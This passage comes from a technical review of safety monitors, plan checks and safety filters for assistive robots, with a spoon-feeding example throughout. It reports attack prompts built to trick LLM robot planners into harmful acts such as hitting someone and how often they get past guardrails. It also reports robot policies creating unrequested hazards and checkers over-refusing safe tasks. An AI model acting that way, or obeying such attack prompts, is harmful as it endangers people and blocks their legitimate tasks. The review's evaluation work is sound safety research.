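Suppose a spoonful normally takes 20 seconds. After 15 seconds, a quarter of the time should remain. If the features indicate that three quarters appears to remain, the score is 0.5 and the arm is well behind. The method scored about 0.78 on the ranking measure in both simulated and real tasks. For feeding, it would need a clock that pauses while the user chews, or it would mistake slow eating for a robot failure.

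### Attention to the wrong object

*OGAM* (Darwish, Yin and colleagues, 2026) checks which objects influence the policy's movements. It starts from the model's attention, the weights that determine how strongly each part of an image affects the model's calculations. It then uses outlines of the objects in the scene to add up the attention on four groups: the objects named in the instruction, the strongest competing object, all other objects and the gripper. For "put the bowl on the plate", attention on the stove would count as competition.

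The monitor then compares the changes in attention with those in a successful run. It allows for differences in speed, so a slow reach does not count as an error for its slowness alone. It ignores the first two seconds and stops the robot only if the pattern stays abnormal for three seconds.

Darwish and colleagues tested OGAM in simulation on four VLAs, using reworded versions of ten kitchen instructions:

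| Policy | Failures stopped | Successful runs stopped | Median time of stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 58 of 67 (87%) | 3 of 63 (4.8%) | 10.3 s |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 13 of 15 (87%) | 5 of 115 (4.3%) | 9.6 s |
| UniVLA | 24 of 25 (96%) | 3 of 105 (2.9%) | 11.5 s |
| π0.5 | 11 of 11 (100%) | 5 of 119 (4.2%) | 5.0 s |

These are strong results for a monitor that needs no examples of failure, although three of the policies failed too rarely to give precise detection rates. In most of the failures OGAM did not detect, the policy attended to the right object but the robot physically missed it. This gap is important for feeding, because a policy can attend to the user's mouth throughout and still push the spoon into a cheek.

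The stopping times are measured from the start of a 20-second run, so they do not show how long the robot had already been doing the wrong thing. Under the three-second rule, it must have been at least three seconds. A spoon moving at 10 cm/s covers 30 cm in that time, more than enough to reach a person's face from well outside any safety margin. OGAM could plausibly stop an arm that has picked up the wrong bowl, but it could not protect a user who suddenly turned their head. Shortening the three seconds would produce more alarms from brief detours that the policy would have corrected.

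Slow failures can still be dangerous. Darwish and colleagues also gave OpenVLA 87 new instructions, many of them impossible in the scene. It completed none, and in 43 runs it carried out or visibly attempted a task from its training instead. Thirteen runs created hazards that nobody had asked for, including tipped wine bottles and a stove left on. A monitor that takes ten seconds to detect a failure could still be useful for a hazard like a stove left on.

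### Predicting the result of the next movement

Most of the signals above reveal a problem only once the policy is behaving oddly. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) also estimates what a proposed movement will lead to before the robot carries it out.

One part of ReAP learns to recognise failure from camera images. Another part takes a compact description of the current image, together with the proposed movements, and predicts what the description will be after those movements. ReAP scores both descriptions for failure in the same way and raises an alarm if either score is too high.

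Liu and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. Guessing would score 0.5. On one simulated benchmark, the predictor alone scored 0.76, but only 0.67 when they gave it movements from a different run of the same task, which shows that the prediction depends on the proposed movement, as it should. On a real robot, the complete monitor scored 0.71 for folding cloth, 0.90 for stacking plates and 0.80 for picking up cubes. The prediction added about 14 milliseconds to each decision.

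In principle, this is the most useful kind of signal for a feeding arm, because an alarm that comes before a movement can prevent it. However, ReAP learns to recognize failure from the outcomes of past runs, so if those runs contain no injuries, it has no examples from which to learn that a movement will cause one. In the real-robot tests, ReAP only recorded its alarms and did not stop the robot, so the tests do not show that it prevented any failures.

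### A model that watches the video

The other part of Sentinel sends a video of the run, a description of the task and the time elapsed to a vision-language model, which judges whether the robot is making progress. The model needs no training on the task. On one set of failures, STAC alone caught 44%, while the two parts together caught 93%.

The model needs to see the video. When Agia gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, only a single image, it classified every successful run in one test as a failure. With video, it correctly classified 91% of them as successes. In ten failed and ten successful runs of a real robot pushing a chair, STAC detected eight failures, the video model detected nine, and the two combined detected all ten, with one false alarm.

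GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond. Agia accepts this because a robot that is making no progress rarely needs an immediate response, and leaves erratic movements to STAC. This division works for an arm that keeps missing the bowl, but less well for one that smoothly pushes a spoon too far. STAC may classify that movement as consistent, and the push may be over long before the video model responds. Newer models can be much faster on narrow questions, such as the one that counted hands in under half a second, but judging progress from video is harder.

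### Setting the threshold from successful runs

A score is useful only with a threshold. Most of these monitors set one by conformal calibration, a statistical method that needs only successful runs. In its simplest form, the developers:

1. Collect $n$ successful runs and record the highest score in each.
2. Choose the false-alarm rate $\alpha$ they are willing to accept, such as 5%.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold.

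With 99 runs and a target of 5%, the threshold is the 95th score. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible positions among the others. The chance that it lands above the threshold is therefore at most 5%:

$$P(\text{alarm at any time} \mid \text{successful run}) \le \alpha$$

Some monitors use a threshold that changes over the run, because scores naturally rise during difficult steps.

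The method needs at least 19 runs to guarantee a false alarm rate of at most 5%, because with fewer the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list of scores. Agia had only ten runs for the real chair-pushing task, so even setting the threshold at the highest score guarantees only a rate of at most one in eleven.

How often a user gets a false alarm also depends on what counts as a run. If a run is a whole meal, a 5% false alarm rate means about one false alarm a week for someone who eats three meals a day. If a run is a single spoonful, the same rate means one or two false alarms in a bowl of thirty spoonfuls.

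The guarantee covers only successful runs, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. Both Agia and Römer and colleagues point out that the guarantee does not ensure that the monitor will catch any particular share of failures.

The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, which means that the new run could just as well have been one of the calibration runs. This assumption often fails in homes, where a caregiver moves the lamp, the table is cluttered, or the user asks for soup in different words. A user whose illness progresses may also sit lower or open their mouth less than when the developers calibrated the monitor.

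Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this problem in *SAFECAST*, which lists assistive robotics among the settings where such failures are concerning. They added clutter and distracting objects to the scene, reworded the instructions, ran the policy again and used the new runs both to train and to calibrate a SAFE monitor. This improved detection in simulation and on a real robot. One of their measures was the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. On a real robot with a policy called π0, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.54, but a monitor that always predicted failure would have scored 0.73 because the policy failed so often. With another policy, the improved monitor scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for always predicting failure.

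Varying the calibration runs is a sensible precaution, but developers can only include changes they have thought of. Under other changes, the actual false-alarm rate can be far from the target. In one set of simulated tests, a SAFE-style monitor tuned to a 5% false-alarm rate interrupted 26.5% of successful runs on held-out tasks.

### Why most stops can be false

Even a monitor that meets its target can stop the robot needlessly most of the time. Suppose a feeding arm makes 1,000 attempts to deliver a spoonful, and 2% of them fail. The monitor catches 90% of failures and has a false-alarm rate of 5%:

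| | Monitor stops the arm | Monitor does nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt would fail | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Attempt would succeed | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Of the 67 stops, 49 (73%) are needless. The false-alarm rate is only 5% because it is those 49 stops as a share of all 980 successful attempts. At that rate, the user has one or two needless interruptions in each bowl of thirty spoonfuls.

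If $p$ is the share of attempts that fail, $d$ the share of failures the monitor catches and $f$ its false-alarm rate, the share of stops that are false is

$$\frac{(1-p)f}{pd + (1-p)f}$$

The share of stops that are false increases as the policy improves. If 20% of attempts failed, the same monitor would make 180 correct stops and 40 needless ones, so only 18% would be false. In the OGAM tests, OpenVLA failed in about half of the runs, so nearly all of OGAM's stops were correct. But if a policy failed only 2% of the time, and the monitor matched OGAM's best result by catching every failure with a false-alarm rate of 4.2%, about two out of three stops would be false.

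Whether a monitor's false stops are acceptable depends on how bad a needless stop is compared with the harm that a correct one prevents. People keep smoke alarms that go off for burnt toast because a fire is so much worse than the noise.

### When is an alarm worth acting on?

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026), a method for testing monitors, tries to answer this question for robots in simulation. It ran two VLAs through 1,562 attempts at table-top tasks, of which 262 failed. It saved the complete state of the simulator and policy at regular checkpoints, then restored each checkpoint many times to try different responses from exactly the same situation. This produced 128,340 alternative continuations, called branches.

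In each branch, the robot either carried on or performed a fixed recovery movement: it paused, in some cases lowered and opened its gripper, pulled back, and then ran the policy again. Of one policy's 66 failed runs, only 14 contained a checkpoint from which carrying on had at least an even chance of success. Allowing the recovery movement as well raised the number of runs with such a checkpoint to 34. In the other 32, neither response had an even chance from any checkpoint.

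The recovery movement did not always help. When the researchers deliberately weakened the policy, 51 of 87 failures contained a checkpoint from which the robot could recover by carrying on, but only 41 contained one from which it could recover by performing the movement. Whether an alarm comes in time therefore depends on how the robot responds to it.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated whether it would save time to stop and start the task again after an alarm. Their unit of cost is one reset of the scene, and a typical successful run costs a tenth of that in time. Stopping a run that would have failed saves the time the robot would have wasted. Stopping one that would have succeeded costs a reset and another attempt. The two balance at a false-alarm rate of

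$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{d\,c\,(T_f - t_d)}{\Delta + C}$$

Here $c$ is the cost of one time step, $T_f$ is the average length of a failed run, and $t_d$ is the average time at which the monitor detects a failure. $\Delta$ is the cost of a needless reset minus the time the interrupted run still needed. $C$ is the expected cost of completing the task when nobody intervenes, which the robot incurs again after a needless reset. A monitor saves time only if its false-alarm rate is below $f^*$.

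The limit is remarkably low. Even an ideal detector that recognised every failure at the first moment could afford a false-alarm rate of only 2.0 to 3.3% on the main tests. A real monitor, which counted how long the robot's hand had barely moved, did much worse:

| Policy | Share of runs that failed | Break-even rate for this monitor | Actual false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 13.7% | 1.01% | 7.25% |
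| π0.5 | 11.4% | 0.45% | 7.04% |

None of the real monitors did clearly better than never intervening on these main tests. Most of them would still have passed the usual measures of detection and timing. One reason is that every failed run lasted until the time limit, so counting steps separated failures from successes perfectly. Römer and colleagues noticed a similar problem with scores that accumulate over a run. A monitor can look accurate because failed runs are long, yet still raise its alarm too late to be useful.

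The results were better in other settings. A SAFE-style monitor gave a small benefit when a weakened policy failed in 34% of runs. Using the recovery movement instead of a full reset also reduced the overhead added by alarms by a factor of 3 to 13. For a feeding arm, this is a good reason to choose a usual alarm response that causes little disruption, such as a short pause over the table.

### Adding the cost of an injury

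The cost model in RESCUE includes time and resets, but not injury. All 262 failures were timeouts in a simulator, with no person at the table. The 2.0 to 3.3% limit is therefore not a reason to avoid sensitive monitors on feeding robots.

The formula can be extended with three quantities, again measured in resets. Let $h$ be the expected cost of injury from a failure that the monitor does not stop, $r$ the share of this cost that a correct stop prevents, and $k$ the expected cost of injury from a needless stop. The break-even rate becomes

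$$f^*_{\text{injury}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{d\,[c\,(T_f - t_d) + r h]}{\Delta + C + \frac{p}{1-p}h + k}$$

The extra term with $h$ in the denominator is there because every new attempt brings its own risk of failure and injury.

Suppose, for illustration, that one failure in 1,000 injures the user and that the designers consider an injury as bad as 1,000 resets, so $h = 1$. With the other figures from the OpenVLA-OFT tests, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate for an ideal detector that prevented every injury would be about 14%, compared with 2.9% when injuries are not counted. This assumes that needless stops never hurt anyone.

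The real monitor in the table also looks better, but only if its alarms come in time:

| Assumption | Break-even rate | Worth using at its actual rate of 7.25%? |
|---|---|---|
| Injury does not count | 1.0% | No |
| Correct stops prevent every injury | 10.9% | Yes |
| Correct stops prevent half of the injury cost | 5.9% | No |
| Correct stops prevent every injury, but a needless stop has an expected injury cost of one reset | 6.3% | No |

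The severity of an injury therefore matters less when the monitor is slow. A very high $h$ justifies many false alarms only when $r$ is well above zero, and a monitor that takes several seconds may prevent almost none of the injuries caused by a sudden movement. None of the experiments described here involved feeding or dressing anyone, so they provide no estimate of $r$ or $k$ for assistive work.

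The harm from a needless stop also changes during the meal. While the spoon is above the bowl, a pause is nearly harmless, so the monitor can use a low threshold. Once the spoon is in the user's mouth, stopping may cause an injury. A single threshold for the whole meal will therefore be too high over the bowl, too low at the mouth, or both.

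## Checking instructions and plans before the robot acts

A plan check examines the instruction or the plan before the robot moves, which leaves time to use a large language model. Failure monitors run while the task is under way, and many would not detect a problem if the arm served scalding soup smoothly and with high confidence.

### Three separate questions

A plan check may have to settle three things, and a plan can pass on one and fail on another:

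- Should the robot do this at all? It should refuse to feed soup to someone who is asleep, however good the plan is.
- Is the plan correct? A plan that moves the spoon to the mouth before scooping any soup is harmless but wrong.
- Does the robot have enough information to begin? "Give me some soup" is a reasonable request, and scooping, lifting and offering is a correct plan. The robot should still wait if it has no information about how hot the soup is.

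### SafeGate, applied to the soup

SafeGate, which Obi and colleagues built around their four categories of hazard, partly covers all three questions. For example, a user might ask for soup when the system has no information about the soup's temperature or whether the user can swallow safely.

In the first of six stages, a language model receives the instruction, a description of the scene, a profile of the user and a list of the robot's abilities. It looks for hazards in the task alone, then in the task in this environment, and then in the task with this user. At each level it considers all four kinds of hazard, which makes twelve cells. For the soup, they might contain:

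| | Physical | Psychological | Operational | Consequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Hot liquid can scald | A spoon near the face can startle | Soup spills from a tilted spoon | A spill makes the floor slippery |
| Environment | The bowl is steaming | Visitors are watching the user eat | Steam blocks the camera | The bowl stands at the table's edge |
| User | The user may choke | The user may feel rushed | The user cannot lean towards the spoon | The user cannot wipe hot soup off their skin |

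The model rates how severe each hazard is and whether the robot can prevent it. It also lists missing facts and marks the critical ones. Here it should flag both the temperature and the user's ability to swallow.

The second stage matches each hazard to a template from a library that people wrote in advance. A template for hot liquids might forbid hot objects near a person's face, with blanks for the object and the person. The software fills in "soup" and "user".

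The third stage decides what happens next. It uses a fixed rule and no language model. The first condition that applies determines the outcome:

1. Reject if the robot cannot prevent a severe hazard.
2. Defer if it is unclear whether the robot can prevent a severe hazard.
3. Defer if a hazard has no template.
4. Defer if a critical fact is missing.
5. Defer if the model is unsure about a critical hazard.
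6. Otherwise, authorise the task.

If the library covers scalding and choking, and the model classifies both as preventable, condition 4 applies. The robot asks about the temperature and about swallowing, then repeats the analysis with the answers. If the library has no template for choking, condition 3 applies first, and someone has to add a template before the robot can serve lunch, even if the user has answered the question about swallowing. This is cautious, but few users could add a template at the table.

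Once the gate authorises the task, the fourth stage combines the templates into a contract. A contract has three kinds of condition:

- An invariant must hold throughout, such as "no hot object is within 30 cm of the user's face".
- A guard must hold before a particular action. For example, the robot must have measured the soup before it moves the spoon to the mouth.
- An abort condition ends the task, for instance if the user coughs.

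A planner then writes a plan with the contract in its prompt, but SafeGate does not rely on the planner to follow it. In the fifth stage, SafeGate steps through the plan before the robot acts and tracks facts such as where the bowl is and whether it is hot. It enforces the contract with Z3, a constraint solver, which is a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. If the plan still breaks the contract after a set number of repairs, SafeGate rejects the task.

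The sixth stage monitors execution. It checks guards before each action, invariants after each action, and abort conditions both before and after. Any violation halts the robot and blocks all further actions.

SafeGate tracks facts such as positions, distances to people and whether objects are hot or sharp, but not coughing, so developers would have to add a way to detect it before using SafeGate for feeding. The fallback controller would also have to work independently of the contract, because the permanent halt would block the action that withdraws the spoon.

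### How well SafeGate did

Obi and colleagues tested the first three stages on 230 written tasks. They compared SafeGate with GPT-4o and Gemini, which each made the decision from a single prompt, and with SELP and RoboGuard, two systems based on logical rules. SafeGate, SELP and RoboGuard also used GPT-4o.

| System | Authorised safe tasks | Authorised unsafe tasks | Deferred on ambiguous tasks |
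|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | Cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | Cannot defer |

SafeGate authorised none of the 100 unsafe tasks and blocked 6 of the 83 safe ones, deferring four and rejecting two. This is a very good result, but the true rate of authorising unsafe tasks could still be as high as 3%. The same team also supplied both the tasks and the hazard templates.

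The last column is more concerning for assistive robots. The soup request is ambiguous while the temperature is unknown, and SafeGate deferred on little more than a quarter of ambiguous tasks. Obi and colleagues argue that it resolved others through its structured reasoning, but also say that its deferral needs further work. Their tables do not show how many of the rest it authorised. GPT-4o on its own deferred on far more of the ambiguous tasks, but also on nearly half of the safe ones.

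SafeGate also blocked all 30 hazardous tasks in a set of simulated household scenes, while RoboGuard authorised 28 of them. The set included no safe tasks, so a system that refused everything would have matched SafeGate. Obi and colleagues describe successful checks in tests on a real robot but give no success rates for those tests.

### Writing a rule in temporal logic

Many plan checks write their rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of steps. Its main operators are $G$ (always), $F$ (eventually), $X$ (at the next step) and $U$ (until). Let $m$ mean that the spoon moves to the mouth and $c$ that the robot has measured the soup and found it cool enough. The rule that the spoon never moves to the mouth until the soup has passed this check is

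$$\neg m \; U \; c$$

Software turns the formula into a machine that reads the plan one step at a time. The machine starts in an "unchecked" state. If it reads $c$, it switches to "checked" and accepts whatever follows. If it reads $m$ while still unchecked, the plan fails. The plan "scoop, measure, offer" therefore passes, while "scoop, offer, measure" fails.

The rule has a gap, because one measurement covers the whole meal. If the caregiver refills the bowl from a boiling pan, the plan still passes. To require a new measurement after every scoop $s$, the rule has to be

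$$G\,(s \rightarrow (\neg m \; U \; c))$$

The meaning of $c$ is just as important. If $c$ meant only that the robot had measured the soup's temperature, a plan could pass the check even if the robot measured 90 °C and served the soup anyway. The logic verifies the order of the steps, but a person still has to choose symbols that stand for the right conditions.

Temporal logic can also help check whether a plan is correct. In *VerifyLLM*, Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov (2025) had a language model translate a household task into a formula. A language model then examined the plan a few steps at a time and moved, removed or added steps. With Anthropic's Claude as the checker, ordering errors fell from 16.5 per plan without any check to 9.5. But each plan was still missing about ten required steps, nearly the same number as without the check. Measuring the soup's temperature is the kind of step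 a plan might leave out.

The formulas contributed little to the improvement. Without them, the language model still reduced ordering errors to 9.8. One reason may be that some formulas were weak. The example formula for making tea requires the robot to heat water, add tea and serve it, but in no particular order. The error counts are also somewhat too high, because differences from a single reference plan count as errors even when the robot's plan is valid.

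Rules can also come from past runs. In *LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025), a language model reviews these runs and writes new temporal-logic rules to prevent wasted or invalid steps, alongside safety rules from experts. The software drops a rule if the planner too often proposes steps that break it. That is sensible for an efficiency rule, but a safety rule, such as one against serving hot soup, should stay however often the planner proposes breaking it.

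### RoboGuard

Handwritten formulas refer to particular objects and places, and a home has too many to list in advance. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with RoboGuard, which starts from general rules in plain language. In the paper's tests, the rules were to respect privacy, not to harm anyone and to avoid hazardous areas.

A language model receives these rules, the list of actions the robot can perform and a map of the objects and people around it. It reasons through each rule and writes formulas for the current scene. If the map contained a hot bowl and a person called Anna, "do not harm anyone" might become $G\,\neg\text{offer}(\text{bowl}, \text{Anna})$. This model never receives the user's instruction, so a manipulative instruction cannot make it relax a rule.

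The second part of RoboGuard runs the proposed plan through the machine for the combined formulas. If the plan passes, the published algorithm returns it unchanged. Otherwise, it returns the safety formulas in the plan's place. This is simpler than the paper's description, which says that RoboGuard repairs the plan so that the robot follows it as closely as safety allows.

In simulation, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that went ahead from 92.3% to 2.3%, and the robot still completed all of the safe tasks. However, the unsafe plans came from deliberate attacks on a wheeled robot, using prompts meant to trick it into acts such as blocking an emergency exit or hitting someone. When the researchers asked for the same acts directly, the planner refused nearly all of them even without RoboGuard, which reduced the share that went ahead from 1.3% to 0.2%.

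The drop from over 92% to below 3% is therefore good evidence of protection against attackers but weak evidence of protection against everyday hazards. In Obi and colleagues' tests, which included everyday requests such as bringing an unidentified bottle to someone in a bedroom, RoboGuard authorised 39% of the unsafe tasks.

### Refusing only the harmful part

RoboGuard and SafeGate accept or block an instruction as a whole. But a user may ask for several things at once, such as "Serve me the soup and leave the stove on to keep the rest warm". Serving the soup may be fine even if leaving the stove on is not.

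*Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) presents RuleGraph, which splits an instruction into parts and judges each in the context of the whole. RuleGraph builds a goal from the acceptable parts and writes a separate plan for each relevant safety rule. It then merges these plans step by step until one plan satisfies every rule. A separate judge checks each plan without seeing the planner's explanation, so a persuasive explanation cannot lead it to accept an unsafe plan.

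On 97 long instructions, most of which mixed harmless and harmful requests, RuleGraph allowed no harmful outcomes and handled 83.5% of the instructions correctly. RoboGuard allowed harmful outcomes on 9.3% and handled only 16.5% correctly. RuleGraph also completed all 40 instructions in a separate set of safe ones. Someone who depends on a robot for lunch is better served by a system that carries out the harmless requests in a mixed instruction than by one that refuses the whole instruction.

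*RoboSafe* (2025) adds checks on each action during the task. It compares the action with the current scene and the robot's recent steps, using three kinds of rule about time:

- A prerequisite must come before a risky action. The robot has to take the fork out of the microwave before switching it on.
- An obligation must follow within a set number of steps, such as turning the stove off after turning it on.
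- An adjacent action must come immediately after another one.

In simulated homes, RoboSafe reduced the share of hazardous tasks that robots carried out from 84% to about 5%, but it also lowered success on safe tasks from 96% to 89%. A stricter system, ThinkSafe, let through 8% of the hazardous tasks, and success on safe tasks fell to 24%. Long tasks with hazards that develop over time remained difficult for all the systems. With RoboSafe, robots planned only 37% of these tasks safely, up from 10%. RoboSafe also measures deadlines in steps rather than seconds, which is a poor fit for a stove that can overheat during one slow step.

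### Asking when several options are plausible

Deferral is also useful when an instruction could mean several things. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, developed KnowNo, the first method to use conformal calibration to decide when a robot planning with a language model should ask. In their example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. KnowNo works as follows:

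1. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the software adds "an option not listed here".
2. The model assigns a probability to each option.
3. KnowNo keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, a person chooses.

Suppose the threshold is 0.3, and the user asks for soup when there are two bowls on the table. If the model gives the tomato soup 0.5 and the mushroom soup 0.4, the robot asks which one. If the user had asked for "the red soup", the tomato soup might get 0.9, and the robot would not need to ask.

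The threshold comes from conformal calibration, the same method that many failure monitors use. Here the calibration data are about 400 example situations in which someone has labelled the correct option. If $C$ is the set of remaining options, $y$ the correct one and $\epsilon$ the failure rate that the developers accept, then

$$P(y \in C) \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

If the person always picks the correct option when it is in the set, the robot chooses the wrong step in at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of cases. For longer tasks, KnowNo applies the same idea to the whole sequence of steps.

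On a mobile robot in an office kitchen, KnowNo planned correctly in 87% of tasks, against a target of 85%. It needed help in 67% of tasks, and without any help its plans were correct in only 62%. With GPT-3.5, an older model that tended to favour certain letters in multiple-choice questions, the plans were still correct in 87% of tasks, but the robot would have asked for help in 86%. The guarantee holds even with a poor model because the robot asks for help more often.

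The guarantee assumes that new situations resemble the calibration examples, that the text describes the scene completely, that the robot can carry out the chosen step and that people answer correctly, which they do not always do, as the section on human override discusses. The guarantee also treats all mistakes alike, so choosing the wrong soup counts as much as putting metal in a microwave.

KnowNo would not protect the user from scalding soup. If there is only one bowl, only one option is plausible, so the robot starts scooping without asking about the temperature. A feeding robot needs to find out which of several actions the user wants, as KnowNo does, and also to ask about facts missing from the instruction, as SafeGate does.

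### What a question costs the user

A robot could avoid many mistakes by asking about everything, but answering takes effort, especially for someone who has difficulty speaking or using a screen. Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024) measured this effort for robot-assisted feeding in *To Ask or Not To Ask*. In an online study, a simulated robot interrupted people every minute or two while they did other tasks, asking them to name a food, draw a box around it or explain why the robot had failed to pick it up. The participants included 14 people with mobility limitations, three occupational therapists who simulated such limitations and 89 people without them. Average workload, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.40 for participants with real or simulated limitations and 0.36 for those without.

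Banerjee and colleagues used the answers to predict how much workload $W$ another question would cause, given the questions the robot had already asked. Their robot chooses among six ways of picking up a piece of food. It estimates each one's chance of success, $\hat r$, with a margin of uncertainty $b$. For the best option (1) and the runner-up (2), it calculates how much better the runner-up might turn out to be:

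$$g = (\hat r_2 + b_2) - (\hat r_1 - b_1)$$

The robot asks if $g > wW$, where $W$ is the predicted workload and $w$ is a weight the designers choose. Suppose the estimates are 0.7 and 0.6, each with a margin of 0.2, so $g = 0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3$. With $w = 0.5$ and a predicted workload of 0.4, the robot asks, because 0.3 is more than 0.2. If recent questions have raised the predicted workload to 0.7, it makes its own choice, because 0.3 is less than 0.35.

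In a test with 19 people, one of whom had multiple sclerosis, this method had a 26% higher success rate than never asking and increased workload 47% less than always asking. In simulations using the workload model for people without limitations, the average success score was 0.67, compared with 0.29 for never asking. With the model based on people with mobility limitations and the therapists, the robot asked less to spare users effort, and the score fell to 0.34, losing most of the benefit of asking.

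This trade-off is reasonable when the worst outcome is a dropped piece of banana, but less so when it is a scald. One proposed way of scoring questions could make things worse here. *PACT* (2026), which studies robots that ask for clarification over a series of tasks, introduces a score that divides accuracy by one plus the number of questions per step:

$$U = \frac{\text{Acc}}{1 + \text{AskRate}}$$

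A robot that is right 95% of the time but asks at every second step scores 0.63, lower than the 0.70 scored by a robot that never asks and is right only 70% of the time. Yet the first robot is preferable if an error means serving someone scalding soup. Questions about serious hazards should therefore be exempt from any limit on how often the robot may ask.

Some ways of reducing the burden are better than leaving out such questions. A temperature sensor can replace the question about the soup, and a caregiver can record any difficulty swallowing once, in advance, and update the record when the user's condition changes. In *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026), people who discussed eating in company with a feeding robot wanted it to communicate little and unobtrusively. Some also imagined caregivers stepping in to redirect it. Settling most questions before the meal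 would suit both wishes.

### Is a checked plan a safe plan?

A formal check will not let a dangerous plan through if the scene description is accurate, the rules cover every hazard, the formulas express the rules correctly and nothing changes after the check. Ravichandran and colleagues prove a version of this for RoboGuard, showing that its output satisfies the safety formulas whatever the planner proposes. However, each of the four conditions can fail.

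The check covers only the scene as described. A description that includes "a bowl of soup" may omit that the soup is steaming or contains nuts. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that RoboGuard needs an accurate map, though it updates its formulas as the map grows. In one test, the robot was free to explore until it discovered a person, and RoboGuard then wrote a formula that prevented a collision. SafeGate adds a further safeguard by listing missing facts, which gives the system a reason to ask about them. This is probably the best way available to handle incomplete descriptions, but it works only if the language model identifies what is missing.

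The rules may also omit a hazard. Obi and colleagues criticize earlier systems for catching only what an engineer thought to check for. SafeGate reduces this problem by using a language model to search for hazards and deferring when the model finds one that has no template. If the model overlooks a hazard, this safeguard is not triggered.

The most serious objection to formal checks is that a language model often writes the formulas. When Taheri and colleagues tested RoboGuard, they found that every harmful plan it approved resulted from a wrong formula. In one case, the instruction was to leave an oven running with its door open. The language model wrote a formula that prohibited turning the oven off, and RoboGuard approved the plan because it satisfied that formula. A grammar check like VerifyLLM's would not have caught the error, because the formula was grammatical.

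One remedy is to have people write the rules and let the model only fill in blanks, as SafeGate does. The model can still choose the wrong object, but it cannot turn a prohibition into its opposite. RuleGraph instead uses several checks, so that later ones can catch earlier mistakes. This worked well in the tests, but all the checks used the same language model, so they may miss the same mistakes. Better models should help too, but newer ones are not always better. When Taheri and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, the share of attacks that got past RoboGuard rose from 5.7% to 10%.

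Finally, the situation can change after the check. The caregiver may swap the bowl, or the user may start to feel sick. SafeGate and RoboSafe check again at each action, but they need an up-to-date description of the situation, and cameras do not always provide one. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) report in *When the World Is the Test Suite* that the best of thirteen vision-language detectors had a balanced accuracy of only 0.77 at judging the outcome of a robot's handling of objects.

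Even with a perfect description, checks between actions miss changes that happen during an action. "Move the spoon to the mouth" is a single action in most plans, and the user can turn their head before it is finished. Only a check that runs during the movement can respond to that.

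## Checking each movement before it is made

A safety filter checks each movement the policy proposes and changes or blocks any that could lead to an unsafe state. It works on a much finer scale than a plan check, which treats "move the spoon to the mouth" as a single step. A filter that runs 15 times a second would check a spoon moving at 10 cm/s about every 7 mm.

A filter also differs from a failure monitor, which raises an alarm and leaves the response to something else. If the policy brings the spoon in too fast, a monitor's alarm may interrupt the meal, while a filter can slow the spoon and let the meal continue. The supervisor's switch is the simplest kind of safety filter, because it either passes a movement unchanged or hands control to the fallback. Other filters change the movement only as much as necessary.

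### Unsafe now or bound to become unsafe

If an arm jerks a full spoon upwards, the soup starts to slide over the rim before it falls. By then, no movement of the arm can prevent the spill. It was also too late to prevent failure when the spoon was moving too fast to brake in time. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes the risk of reaching such states as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control.

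*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated task in which an arm lifts a green block from between two red ones. In one run, it was already inevitable at step 14 that the red blocks would fall, and they had fallen by step 28. A filter that recognised only fallen blocks would have been 14 steps late.

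A useful filter therefore has to keep the robot out of every state from which failure is unavoidable. Engineers can write a rule that leaves enough margin, or have a computer calculate which states those are.

### A speed limit that depends on distance

The usual way to write such a rule is a control barrier function. This is a function $h(x)$ of the robot's state that is positive in safe states, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the condition that every movement $u$ must satisfy:

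$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The robot may move towards the limit, but it must slow down as it gets closer.

Suppose the spoon must stay at least 2 cm from the user's face. If $d$ is the distance in metres, then $h = d - 0.02$. With $\alpha(h) = 2h$, a rate of 2 per second, the approach speed $v$ must satisfy

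$$v \le 2(d - 0.02)$$

The spoon may approach at 0.20 m/s when it is 12 cm away, but only at 0.04 m/s when it is 4 cm away. Even at the highest permitted speed, the remaining gap to the 2 cm limit, $h$, only halves every 0.35 seconds, so the spoon never crosses the limit. An earlier version of the condition did not allow $h$ to decrease, so the spoon could not have approached.

The rule also works if a sensor error lets the spoon get too close. At 1 cm, the formula gives a limit of −0.02 m/s, so the spoon must move away at 2 cm/s or faster.

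To correct a movement, the filter looks for the closest one that satisfies the condition:

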